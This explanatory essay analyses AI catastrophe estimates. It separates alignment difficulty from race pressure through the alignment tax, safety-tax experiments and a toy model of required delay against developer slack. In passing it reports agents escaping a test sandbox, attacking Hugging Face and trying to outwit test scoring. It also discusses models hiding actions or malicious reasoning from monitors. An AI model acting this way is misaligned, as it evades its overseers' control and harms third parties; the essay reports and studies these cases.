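# Race Dynamics and Competitive Deployment Pressure in AI Catastrophe Estimates

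## The two questions inside a catastrophe estimate

A catastrophe estimate is a stated probability that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction, a permanent loss of human control, or harm of similar scale. People informally call it p(doom), short for "probability of doom". A Boston programmer apparently coined the term in 2009, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, later popularized it, according to L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*. Estimates from AI researchers, company heads, forecasters and members of the public vary enormously.

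Anyone who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe has to make at least two judgements. The first is about engineering, and concerns how hard it is to build a very capable AI system that stays under human control. The second is about behaviour, and concerns whether the companies and countries competing to build such systems will take the time and effort this requires. Most people who publish an estimate give only the combined number. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported a warning that involves both judgements. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 that both companies were recklessly racing to build systems they could not fully control or comprehend. His warning combines a claim about how the companies behave with a claim about how controllable the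 technology is.

### What the numbers refer to

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has periodically surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. It asks them how likely AI progress is to lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, with no deadline. In the latest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less in the journals and conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list.

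Answers vary very widely around the median. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the quartiles of the same survey are 1% and 25%. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of 1,321 answers in the previous round, from 2023, ranged from 0% to 70%.

Other people's estimates are for other outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a panel of experts' estimates for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of everyone alive within a five-year period. In the survey of May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and at 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.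 The Los Angeles Times reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%.

The three estimates of about 10% refer to different outcomes. AI Impacts' respondents were estimating the chance of extinction or lasting disempowerment at any date. The forecasting panel's 10% assumes rapid progress and covers a disaster that most of humanity could survive. Hubinger's forecast is far graver than either, because he meant that everybody would die within ten years.

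Some people name an outcome without giving a number. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, spoke of "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. People could survive a loss of control in that sense. Other estimates count much smaller harms as catastrophes. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophe by 2030. "Catastrophe" there meant more than a million deaths, civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, or more than $100 billion in losses, which a single large hurricane can cause.

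*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* raises a more basic objection to all of these figures. It argues that no validated model or method supports them, and that a precise-looking percentage gives vague fears unearned authority. The criticism of the method seems right, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes to estimate from. But the figures do summarise what people believe, and one can ask which beliefs went into them without trusting the final number.

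### Alignment, and who pays for it

Alignment is the work of building an AI system that reliably pursues the goals its developers intended and no others. It is hard because developers train a modern system by rewarding the results they want, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the system may learn something that only resembles the intended goal. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes systems that follow an instruction literally but defeat its purpose. It also describes the more worrying possibility of a system that behaves well in training and shows other priorities once it has the power to act on them.

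A July 2026 incident illustrates the problem on a small scale. During a cybersecurity test, AI agents from OpenAI (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody at OpenAI had wanted this to happen. About 700 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test scored them and how to outwit it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

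Alignment difficulty is the amount of work, time and lost performance it takes to reliably align systems far more capable than today's. The alignment tax is the performance, money or time developers give up by building the safe version of a system instead of the unsafe one. A catastrophe estimate therefore depends on how large the tax is and whether developers will accept it.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such measures remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legal requirements. A developer may forgo precautions because its managers do not believe in the danger or never looked for it. Competitive deployment pressure is the incentive to train or release a system sooner,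 or with fewer safeguards, because a rival might get there first. It is a separate problem because it also affects managers who do believe in the danger.

Published estimates already include forecasters' assumptions about human behaviour, usually without stating them. One of Hanania's readers commented that some of the low estimates surely reflect an expectation that governments will ban or curb the technology. Someone who says 2% may think the technology is benign, or may think it is lethal and that people will stop it. The written reasoning of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel supports this. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt, and some panellists expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity.

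Question wording can remove these assumptions. The organisers of a public event at Harvard University adapted AI Impacts' question and added the word "unimpeded" in parentheses. A respondent who reads that word literally excludes the chance that anyone intervenes. The median answer before the event fell between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists the added word as one of several explanations for the gap, and the self-selected audience may well account for more of it.

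### Four combinations

Suppose a company has built an AI system that can do most of the company's research, and its staff discover in testing that the system sometimes hides its actions from them. Fixing this may take few resources or many, and the company may or may not commit them.

| | The company pays | The company does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| The repair takes two weeks | It postpones the launch by two weeks and releases a safe system. Hardly anyone outside notices. | A rival has announced a launch for Friday. The company releases the unrepaired system on Thursday. |
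| The repair takes two years | It waits two years. Its rivals wait as well, because a law or treaty binds them all. The safe system arrives late. | It waits four months, longer than it has ever waited for anything. Then a rival draws level, and it releases the unrepaired system. |

The right-hand column contains the cases that risk catastrophe. An unrepaired system might not cause a disaster, but the table ignores luck. "Pays" here means doing whatever the repair actually requires. A company that spends two weeks on a repair that needs two years belongs in the bottom right-hand cell, even if it sincerely believed two weeks was enough. If no repair exists, "pays" means not building the system.

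The company that launches on Thursday fails only because of its conduct. The repair existed and the company could easily have delayed the launch to make it, so another year of alignment research would have shortened the delay by a few days without changing the outcome. Somebody with the power to hold the launch, such as a regulator, an outside inspector or a stubborn board, could have changed it.

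The company that waits four months, by contrast, is still twenty months short, however conscientious its managers are. Research could shorten the two years to a delay that a company can accept while its rivals continue, or a speed limit binding every competitor could let all of them wait the full two years. People who work on the research do not always think it would help more than such a limit. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who announced after winning a Fields Medal in 2026 that he would turn to AI safety, has founded an institute to bring mathematicians into the field. Yet Gowers (2026) reports in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that Tsimerman readily admits an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more than a better theory of safety, especially in the short term.

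In that last case, it makes little sense to ask whether difficulty or competition was to blame, because either an easier repair or patient rivals would have prevented the disaster. Surveys sometimes force the choice anyway. Kauk put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models and asked each for one primary cause out of four. "Rogue AI", meaning the inherent difficulty of controlling very intelligent systems, took 88% of the answers and "AI race" took 10%. This is weak evidence about the world, since the models probably echo what people have written, as Kauk acknowledges. The wording of the prompt is more interesting, because the models are told that the causes can interact but must still pick one. The 272-expert study likewise lists an AI arms race (16.6% by 2030, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*) separately from dangerous capabilities (21.5%). Grey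 and Segerie instead class race dynamics as a "risk amplifier", something that makes every other kind of risk more likely and more severe, which better fits the case of the four-month company.

### Two races

"The AI race" can mean either of two contests, and they differ in who could call them off.

The inter-lab race is competition among AI companies, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other leading American ones. They compete for customers, investment and staff, and to be first with systems that can do most human work. Any one of them could drop out at any time, all of them could agree to slow down, or the American government could bind most of them by law. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts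 the chance of human extinction at about one half, thinks this falls short. SMARTmania reports that he thinks the companies exaggerate how far they face a pure coordination problem and that they could stop unilaterally.

In the US–China race, the two countries' governments and AI industries compete for military and economic advantage. No authority stands above both governments, so only they can end the race, either by agreement or by one side's decision to hold back. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), halting it would take even broader coordination, among all relevant companies and governments worldwide. A majority of the American national-security professionals surveyed for the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level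 they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey.

A policy that eases one race can do nothing for the other. An American law that made every American company wait six months would treat those companies equally in the race between labs, but it would give China six months to gain on the US. Opponents of such laws often bring up China for this reason. The two races are also connected by open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download, run and modify. Once a Chinese company publishes one, American companies face a free competitor, and no government can recall the copies.

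### What a rising estimate can mean

Between the 2023 and 2024 rounds of AI Impacts' survey, the median catastrophe estimate doubled from 5% to 10%. Respondents each gave only one number, so we can't tell from the survey whether the rise reflects their view of alignment research or something else. Portfolio reports that over the same period, their median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2047 to 2042. Some may have raised their estimates simply because they expected less time for everything, including research and regulation.

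Competition can also change a catastrophe estimate, even when the science stays the same. Suppose a forecaster believes that making a certain system safe requires a year's delay, and that the leading company is eighteen months ahead and willing to spend twelve of those months on safety. Then a rival releases a model that puts it only three months behind. The forecaster's estimate goes up, perhaps by a lot, although the safety work still takes a year. If research had cut the necessary delay from twelve months to six while the rival was catching up, the two changes might have roughly cancelled out, leaving the estimate where it was.

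## The alignment tax and what it takes to pay it

The year's delay in that example is an alignment tax measured in time. A company with plenty of money and computing power may have no time to spare. Even a company with enough of all three may choose not to spend them on alignment.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea of an alignment tax came from Yudkowsky, according to *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, but Christiano popularised the term. In *Desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano points out that anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI system by building a spreadsheet instead, so the important question is how much one has to sacrifice for safety. He would count an alignment method as a success only if the share of resources it takes up falls towards zero as AI systems become more powerful.

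Christiano had two reasons for setting such a demanding standard. First, a developer can't safely be alone in using a method that reduces efficiency, because the most efficient systems will then come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe. Second, people can usually recognise a method that loses almost no efficiency, but find it very hard to estimate a larger loss, which leaves plenty of room for wishful thinking. He still expected society to be "able and willing to pay some efficiency cost", but thought that a larger loss would make the necessary coordination harder.

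Christiano placed the tax in a wider scheme in a 2019 talk at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement. In this scheme, technical research can reduce the tax, and part of AI policy is a way to improve society's ability to pay what remains. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out in a comment on *AI alignment landscape* that the scheme applies the tax only to making systems try to do what people want, not to making them competent.

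In a wiki entry, markovial and Dakara describe two extremes of the alignment tax and expect the actual tax to fall somewhere between them. If the tax is zero, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. If the tax is total, alignment destroys all of the system's performance, and people must choose between unaligned AI and no benefits from AI.

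### Performance, development and time

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided the tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax is any ability a model loses through alignment. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, whose conservative safeguards at launch made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and attracted more users, although Leike notes that they differed in other ways too. One can express a performance tax as extra computation. If an aligned model must produce two answers and keep the better one to match its unaligned counterpart, each question takes twice the computation, which is a tax of 100%.

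A development tax is the labour and money spent on alignment, such as researchers' time and payments to people who rate the model's answers. Leike guessed that InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost roughly 5% to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3.

A time-to-deployment tax is the time needed to turn a newly trained model into a sufficiently aligned one. This took about nine months for GPT-3. OpenAI later cut it to about three months because it could reuse much of the data and code. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) made a similar division before Leike, distinguishing whether a safe system can compete on performance, cost and date.

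Time matters most in a race because it is the hardest of the three to buy. A rich company can run its model twice on every question or hire more people to rate answers, but many alignment steps must happen in sequence. Staff have to collect human comparisons before they can train a model on them, and finish training before they can test the result. Rivals keep working in the meantime, so a three-month delay can shorten a company's lead by three months.

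The importance of the other taxes depends on what the system is for. Leike thinks that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for a company selling access to a language model, since its customers can easily switch. He is much less concerned about taxes on AI systems that do alignment research. If such research cost 1% as much as developing the next AI system, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%. Delay is still a problem for these systems, because if alignment research falls behind, people have to slow or pause AI development until it catches up.

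The required delay is the alignment tax measured in time, or how long a developer must hold a system back to make it safe. In *Aligning adds time*, Yudkowsky proposes a minimum delay for very advanced AI. He compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One cuts every possible corner, while the other hurries where it can but is careful enough to have a better than 25% chance of success. He expects the careful project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. It would therefore take at least three years if the reckless project takes two, and at least twelve if the reckless project takes ten.

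Yudkowsky argues mainly by analogy with other kinds of engineering. NASA has written almost bug-free code for some projects, at what he estimates is a hundred times the usual cost per line. He says most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding. He also argues that developers who don't fully understand their system have to strengthen all of it, because they can't know beforehand which part will fail.

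These comparisons make some delay very plausible, but the 50% figure is a judgement. Yudkowsky chose products for which a single failure can be disastrous, and someone who expects AI developers to have many chances to correct their mistakes would choose other products.

### What researchers have measured

Researchers can't measure the alignment tax on systems that don't exist yet, but they have measured the tax of making existing models better behaved. In an early case, Leike reports that OpenAI found during InstructGPT's training that the model had become worse at some standard tests of question answering and translation. OpenAI recovered most of the lost performance by mixing some of the original training text back in.

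Human raters significantly preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. For most customers, then, the performance tax was negative, since alignment training made the model more useful to them. The comparison left out the usefulness lost when safeguards block legitimate requests.

The same question came up again with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an openly available reasoning model, to refuse harmful requests, using two sets of 1,000 examples. The SafeChain examples show long reasoning before a refusal, while the DirectRefusal examples show a short, fixed thought and an immediate refusal. They then tested the model on mathematics, PhD-level science and 1,000 new harmful questions.

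| Version of the model | Average score on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before it was trained to reason. SafeChain lowered the model's score by seven points and roughly halved its harmful answers. After SafeChain training, a second reasoning model, LIMO32B, lost eight points on the science test and gave slightly more harmful answers than before.

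Later researchers have tried to reduce these losses. Huang and colleagues had noticed that SafeChain lowered a third model's science test score by only one point, and suspected this was because a related DeepSeek model had written the examples for the model, DeepSeek32B. *ThinkSafe* (2026) applies a similar idea by having each model generate its own safety examples. This made a very small model safer than a common form of reinforcement learning did, with comparable reasoning and much less training time. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes another approach, which is to freeze the parameters most important for reasoning while safety training changes the rest.

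Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, claim to have effectively eliminated the tax. They define it as

tax = max(0, reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after it)

By this formula, SafeChain's tax on s1.1-32B was 63.4 − 56.3, or about 7 points. At each training step, their method finds the parameter change that would improve safety and the one that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that would harm reasoning. To a first approximation, the safety training then can't make the model reason any worse. When the conflict is severe, this would remove most of the safety change, so the method also favours reasoning examples that conflict with safety as little as possible.

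Sun and colleagues report success on models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as general performance that safety training "inevitably" sacrifices. If other groups can reproduce the result, that definition is too strong. But Sun and colleagues' formula covers only lost reasoning ability. Their method also has development taxes, because it needs a powerful second model to grade the answers and another to write grading guidelines.

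Developers may also have to give up performance to keep a model's written reasoning readable. A person or another AI system can then monitor the reasoning for signs that the model is planning something its developers forbade. Monitoring works only while the monitor can follow the reasoning and the reasoning reflects what the model actually does. A developer who wants to keep monitoring possible has to avoid any training method that would produce better answers through unreadable reasoning. Christiano warned that it is very hard to judge how much a developer gives up by ruling out a technique, since that depends on how useful the technique would have been. A company might lose nothing for years and then find that a rival has overtaken it by using the method the company ruled out.

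Safety training can make monitoring harder. Sun and colleagues reward models for reasoning that contains nothing malicious, which is sensible if users can read that reasoning. But the reward might also teach a model to leave malicious content out of its reasoning without changing its behavior.

### From today's models to more capable ones

The experiments on reasoning models mostly measure how well a model refuses harmful requests. Huang and colleagues give "what is the f word in spanish?" as one example of a harmful question. After SafeChain training, the model still tried to answer it and got the word wrong. A model could refuse every such question and still behave like the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because nobody had asked those agents to attack anything.

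The experiments also depend on someone being able to recognise a bad answer. Leike expected existing training methods to stop working once models did tasks that people struggle to evaluate, and thought developers would need AI systems to help evaluate them. If he is right, the three months OpenAI needed for its later models are weak evidence of how long developers would need to delay a system that does most of a company's research. The two safety-training runs on s1.1-32B took about ten and fifteen minutes, which doesn't predict that delay either.

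The measurements show that the tax depends heavily on the method. Huang and colleagues trained the same model for the same number of rounds on two different sets of 1,000 examples, and its performance fell by 7 points with one set and 31 points with the other. Within about a year, researchers reported much smaller losses. This counts against the belief that safety always requires a large loss of performance. It is very weak evidence about the required delay, which most of these studies didn't set out to measure.

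### Ability and willingness

Slack is the longest delay that a developer is both able and willing to accept. The leading company in the earlier example had twelve months of slack until its rival closed the gap to three months. Its slack then fell to three months at most, even though its managers were as willing to wait as before.

A company's ability to pay the alignment tax depends mainly on its lead, its money and its computing power. Its lead is the amount of time it is ahead of its nearest rival. Money lets the company survive without the revenue from a launch, and spare computing power lets it run safety tests without stopping other work.

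Whether managers will accept the alignment tax depends on what they believe about the danger and what they stand to gain or lose. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) say that customers, courts and regulators normally give companies reasons to make safe products, but they think these reasons are weaker in AI. Customers can't easily tell how safe a complex system is, so they can't refuse to buy a dangerous one, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Managers may also overestimate the value of being first. Companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's research, and some economists think this often outweighs the advantage of arriving early.

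Law can make companies both more willing and more able to wait. If a government makes one company liable for the damage its systems cause, that company has more reason to wait but is no more able to, because its rivals are as close as before. A rule that limits every competitor's speed also makes the company more able to wait. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, proposes combining liability with an arrangement for the winner to share its prize with the losers. Coming second would then be less bad, so each competitor would have less reason to hurry.

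### When one of them is missing

Suppose a company is two years ahead of everyone else and launches its system as soon as it works. It could have waited but was unwilling to. Askell and colleagues note that a larger lead gives a company less incentive to trade safety for speed. But a company can be impatient even without rivals, because each day of delay costs it revenue from customers who would pay for the unaligned system now. A treaty that slowed its competitors would not change its decision, but a liability law might. If its managers wrongly believe that a secret project is about to overtake them, however, then competition has shaped their decision even though the rival doesn't exist.

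The opposite case is a cautious company with no lead. Its managers would gladly wait a year, but a less careful rival would launch next month. The company can hold back its own system, and may be right to do so, but it can't make the rival do the same. The rival's system would still lack the extra alignment work, and it may be the one that causes the catastrophe. *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn* therefore calls for a highly safety-conscious developer with the resources to reach advanced AI with more than a year to spare. Such a developer would also need good security, since a rival that stole its work could eliminate the lead overnight.

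Outsiders struggle to tell an unwilling company from an unable one, because the unwilling company has every reason to say that it is unable. Irving's complaint that AI companies exaggerate their coordination problem is about this. A single hurried launch doesn't show which kind a company is. Its behavior when its lead grows is more revealing, since a willing company will spend some of the extra time on safety.

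A company may also not know that its system needs more safety work. Suppose it is a year ahead and its managers would accept a year's delay, but they launch a system with a dangerous fault because their tests didn't reveal it. Askell and colleagues observe that companies with inaccurate information about their products will invest too little in safety, however strongly their customers demand it. Whether this company was unwilling to pay the alignment tax depends on why the tests missed the fault. If no known test would have found it, the problem was technical. If a six-month test would have found it and the managers chose a two-week test to stay ahead, they were unwilling to pay the part of the tax that comes from testing.

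### A low tax can go unpaid

Some alignment researchers expect the tax to be small because they think the most promising methods suit the systems that companies are already building. For example, a developer could give an AI agent based on a language model its goals in ordinary language, and have separate copies of the model check each plan before the agent acts. Proponents concede that they don't yet know whether this would keep working in a system that continues to learn and change itself.

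*The case for a negative alignment tax* considers the more optimistic possibility that alignment could make systems more useful overall. InstructGPT is a good precedent. If all alignment worked like that, companies would adopt it without a law or treaty.

Even a small but positive alignment tax can discourage precautions. They seem like a small burden after an embarrassing failure, but before a launch, as *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* points out, managers are more conscious that a faster rival may beat them or that the precautions may prove unnecessary. The company bears the full burden of a delay immediately, while most of the benefit goes to other people and may never become visible.

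Even when alignment work improves a model's performance, making the performance tax negative, a company in a race may not wait for it. Customers preferred InstructGPT, but the alignment work on GPT-3 still took about nine months. A company whose rival is three months behind might launch a worse, less safe product now and plan to release the better one later. The optimists are probably right that lower taxes make companies more likely to do alignment work, but a company under pressure will care most about the delay, and the optimists have the least evidence about that tax.

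### Whether the tax counts as difficulty

People who use the term "the alignment problem" differ on how far solving it includes lowering the tax. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, includes in his definition in *What is it to solve the alignment problem* that people can obtain "some significant portion" of the benefits of superintelligent AI. A solution that sacrificed many of those benefits could still qualify, and a failure to adopt it would then be a political failure. By Christiano's standard, researchers who had found only a method with a high tax would still have work to do. Yudkowsky remarks that alignment could be easy in theory and still take 50% more development time in practice.

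Here, the size of the tax, including any required delay, counts as part of alignment difficulty. Alignment would therefore still count as difficult if the method for achieving it were fully understood but took two years to apply.

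## How to separate difficulty from competition in one number

A two-year repair leads to disaster only if somebody launches before it is finished. A catastrophe estimate therefore depends on how the repair time compares with the time until launch. A small model can make this comparison explicit. Its probabilities and delays are all invented to illustrate the reasoning.

### Two lengths of time

Let T be the required delay, counted from the day the first developer could launch a system capable of causing a catastrophe. Let S be the slack of the least patient developer able to build such a system, counted from the same day. If T is longer than S, somebody launches an unsafe system, and the model treats that as a catastrophe. The estimate is then

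catastrophe estimate = P(T > S)

which is the probability that the required delay exceeds the slack. A forecaster knows neither length. Their view of alignment difficulty is a probability distribution over T, meaning a list of possible delays with a probability for each, and their view of the race is a distribution over S.

The least patient developer determines S, because one launch is enough. If four companies would wait a year and a fifth would wait a week, S is a week. Extra competitors therefore tend to shorten S even if none of them is unusually reckless. If each of five developers independently has a 90% chance of waiting long enough, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

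### How race news moves an estimate

Three hypothetical forecasters agree about the race but not about alignment. The table shows the probability each assigns to four ranges of T. All three first believe that S is 12 months. When a rival catches up with the leading company, they all conclude that S has fallen to 1 month.

| Forecaster | T up to 1 month | 1 to 12 months | 1 to 10 years | Longer | Estimate if S is 12 months | Estimate if S is 1 month |
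|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Optimist | 90% | 8% | 2% | 0% | 2% | 10% |
| Pessimist | 5% | 5% | 10% | 80% | 90% | 95% |

With 12 months of slack, the middle forecaster adds the probabilities of delays longer than a year, 20% and 10%, to get 30%. With 1 month of slack, delays of 1 to 12 months also become fatal, which adds 30 points. The estimate doubles to 60% even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about alignment.

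In general, when slack falls from an old value to a new one, the estimate rises by

P(new slack < T ≤ old slack)

or the probability that the required delay lies between the two. The pessimist's estimate rises by only 5 points because they already thought a year was too short. The optimist's rises by only 8 because they think a month is probably enough. People with middling views move most, since they are the ones who think a few months could make the difference. An extreme case is a forecaster who is certain that alignment takes six months, whose estimate would jump from 0% to 100%.

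This ranking is in percentage points. The optimist's estimate has grown fivefold while the middle forecaster's has doubled, so a headline about a p(doom) quintupling could describe a small change in percentage points.

If a common rule raised slack from 12 months to ten years, the middle forecaster's estimate under the formula would fall from 30% to 10%, and the optimist's from 2% to zero. The pessimist's would fall only from 90% to 80%, because they expect alignment to take longer than ten years.

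Real news seldom establishes the value of S. If the middle forecaster thinks S is equally likely to be 1 month or 12 months, and is independent of T, their estimate is the average of 60% and 30%, or 45%. If news then raises the probability that S is 1 month from 50% to 80%, the estimate rises to 54%.

### The same 30% from different beliefs

A fourth forecaster thinks alignment is fairly easy, assigning probabilities of 70%, 20%, 8% and 2% to the four ranges of T, but also thinks that some developer will wait only a month. Their estimate is 20 + 8 + 2, or 30%, the same as the middle forecaster who expects 12 months of slack.

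The fourth and middle forecasters would appear to agree if asked only for their p(doom), but they would disagree about almost any policy. A rule that made every developer wait 12 months would cut the fourth forecaster's estimate to 10% and leave the middle forecaster's unchanged, because it already assumes such a wait.

Readers can separate the effects of difficulty and competition by comparing risk estimates conditional on different assumptions about the race. Greenblatt (2025), for example, puts the risk of an AI takeover between 7% and 75% in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, depending on the political will for safety work.

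### Dividing up a change

Forecasters can change their minds about both questions at once. In a hypothetical year, the middle forecaster concludes from new research that alignment is easier than they thought, so their probabilities for T shift from 40/30/20/10 to 60/20/12/8, while S falls from 12 months to 1. The forecaster's estimate rises from 30% to 40% even though they have become more optimistic about alignment.

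To divide the ten-point rise between the two causes, one needs four numbers.

| | S is 12 months | S is 1 month |
|---|---|---|
| Old belief about T | 30% | 60% |
| New belief about T | 20% | 40% |

The forecaster started at the top left and finished at the bottom right. The other two cells each combine an old belief with a new one. If the belief about the race changes first, the estimate rises from 30% to 60%, so the race adds 30 points, and the new belief about alignment then subtracts 20. If the belief about alignment changes first, the estimate falls from 30% to 20%, so alignment subtracts 10 points, and the race then adds 20. Both orders give the correct total of +10 points, but the size of each part depends on the order.

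The two orders of counting give different results because the harm from losing slack depends on how hard alignment is at the time. The chance that T lies between 1 and 12 months was 30% under the old belief and is 20% under the new one. Compared with counting alignment first, counting the race first therefore adds ten percentage points to both the harm attributed to the race and the benefit attributed to the research.

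Economists call this an interaction effect. Here it is the sum of the starting and ending estimates minus the two hybrids, or 30 + 40 − 60 − 20 = −10. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) shows that when two factors change, each order assigns the whole interaction to one of them, which in this example is the factor that changes second. The orders agree if there is no interaction. If the new belief had been 50/30/12/8, the race would have added 30 points and alignment would have subtracted 10 in either order.

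Banks have the same problem when they explain why this year's forecast of loan losses differs from last year's. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) describes how analysts replace one input at a time and rerun the forecast after each replacement. The inputs' contributions always add up to the total change, but their sizes generally depend on the order of replacement. One remedy is to average each input's contribution over every possible order. For the middle forecaster, the race then accounts for +25 points, the average of +30 and +20, and alignment accounts for −15, the average of −20 and −10.

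The order can matter even more than this. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) attributes about 91% or 39% of the extra risk from racing to a contest between AI companies, depending on the order, and 65% on average.

### What the average assumes

Averaging is less arbitrary than it may look. *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) describes it as a heuristic, but explains that one can also derive it from the Shapley value, a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing what a group earns among its members.

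Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, list four conditions that only the Shapley value satisfies. The shares must add up to the whole. Members who always contribute the same amount must receive the same share, and a member who never contributes anything must receive nothing. If the group plays two games, each member's share of the combined earnings must equal the sum of their shares in each game.

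The rule gives every order equal weight. For two factors, it splits the interaction equally, with −5 points for the race and −5 for alignment. Herin and colleagues point out that other weights are possible. If the order that starts with the race had three quarters of the weight, the race would account for +27.5 points and alignment for −17.5. Shapley described his value as an assessment "based on either ignorance or disregard of the social organization of the players".

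Someone explaining a real forecast may know the order of events. If the rival caught up in January, the research came out in June, and the forecaster updated after each event, then the estimate went from 30% to 60% to 40%. In that case, counting the race first correctly describes how the forecaster's opinion changed. But the race would have added only 20 points, not 30, if the rival had caught up after the research came out.

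An average can also hide the fact that a factor raises the estimate in one order of counting and lowers it in the other. Suppose the middle forecaster instead decides that alignment is either quick or close to hopeless, and their probabilities change to 60/5/20/15. With S falling from 12 months to 1, the estimate again rises from 30% to 40%. Counting the race first attributes +30 points to the race and −20 to the new view of alignment. Counting alignment first attributes +5 to each. The averages are +17.5 for the race and −7.5 for alignment, which makes the forecaster look more optimistic about alignment, although their new view lowers the estimate if developers will wait only a month and raises it if they will wait a year.

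Such reversals also occur in real data. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) compares deaths among men and women in intensive care, using a standard method for separating differences in patients' condition from differences in how that condition relates to their chance of dying. In one set of patients, men's condition on admission seemed to put them at higher risk when women were the reference group and at slightly lower risk when men were, though the second result was not statistically distinguishable from zero. With simple linear regression, 27 of 139 selections of patients, some of them overlapping, produced at least one reversal, but only two of the 27 were statistically significant at the 5% level. The paper recommends always reporting the results with each group as the reference. Anyone dividing up a change in a catastrophe estimate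 should likewise report both results, and give their average only alongside them.

### Where the model is too simple

The model has so far treated T and S as independent, but the estimate depends heavily on how they are related. Take the middle forecaster's original beliefs about T, and let S have an equal chance of being 1 month or 12. If T and S are independent, the estimate is 45%. If developers always wait the full 12 months in the cases where alignment takes between 1 and 12 months, the estimate is 30%. If they wait only 1 month in all those cases, it is 60%. The forecaster's separate beliefs about T and S are the same in all three versions.

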